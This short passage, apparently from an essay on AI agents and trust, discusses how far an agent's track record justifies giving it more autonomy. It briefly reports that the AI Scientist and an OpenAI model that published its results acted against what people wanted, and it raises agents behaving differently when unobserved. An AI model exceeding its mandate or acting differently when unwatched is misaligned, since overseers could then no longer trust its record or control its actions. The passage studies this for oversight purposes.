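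People can partly test how well agents interpret instructions. The AI Scientist and the OpenAI model that published its results both did things that people had not wanted, but agents also complete much routine work without such trouble. An employer can give an agent more freedom as its record grows, as with a new employee, provided it behaves the same way when nobody is checking. But that record grows fastest on short, familiar jobs whose results people can check. A year of accurate bookkeeping is good evidence of how an agent will handle next month's books, but much weaker evidence of how it would design a reactor.
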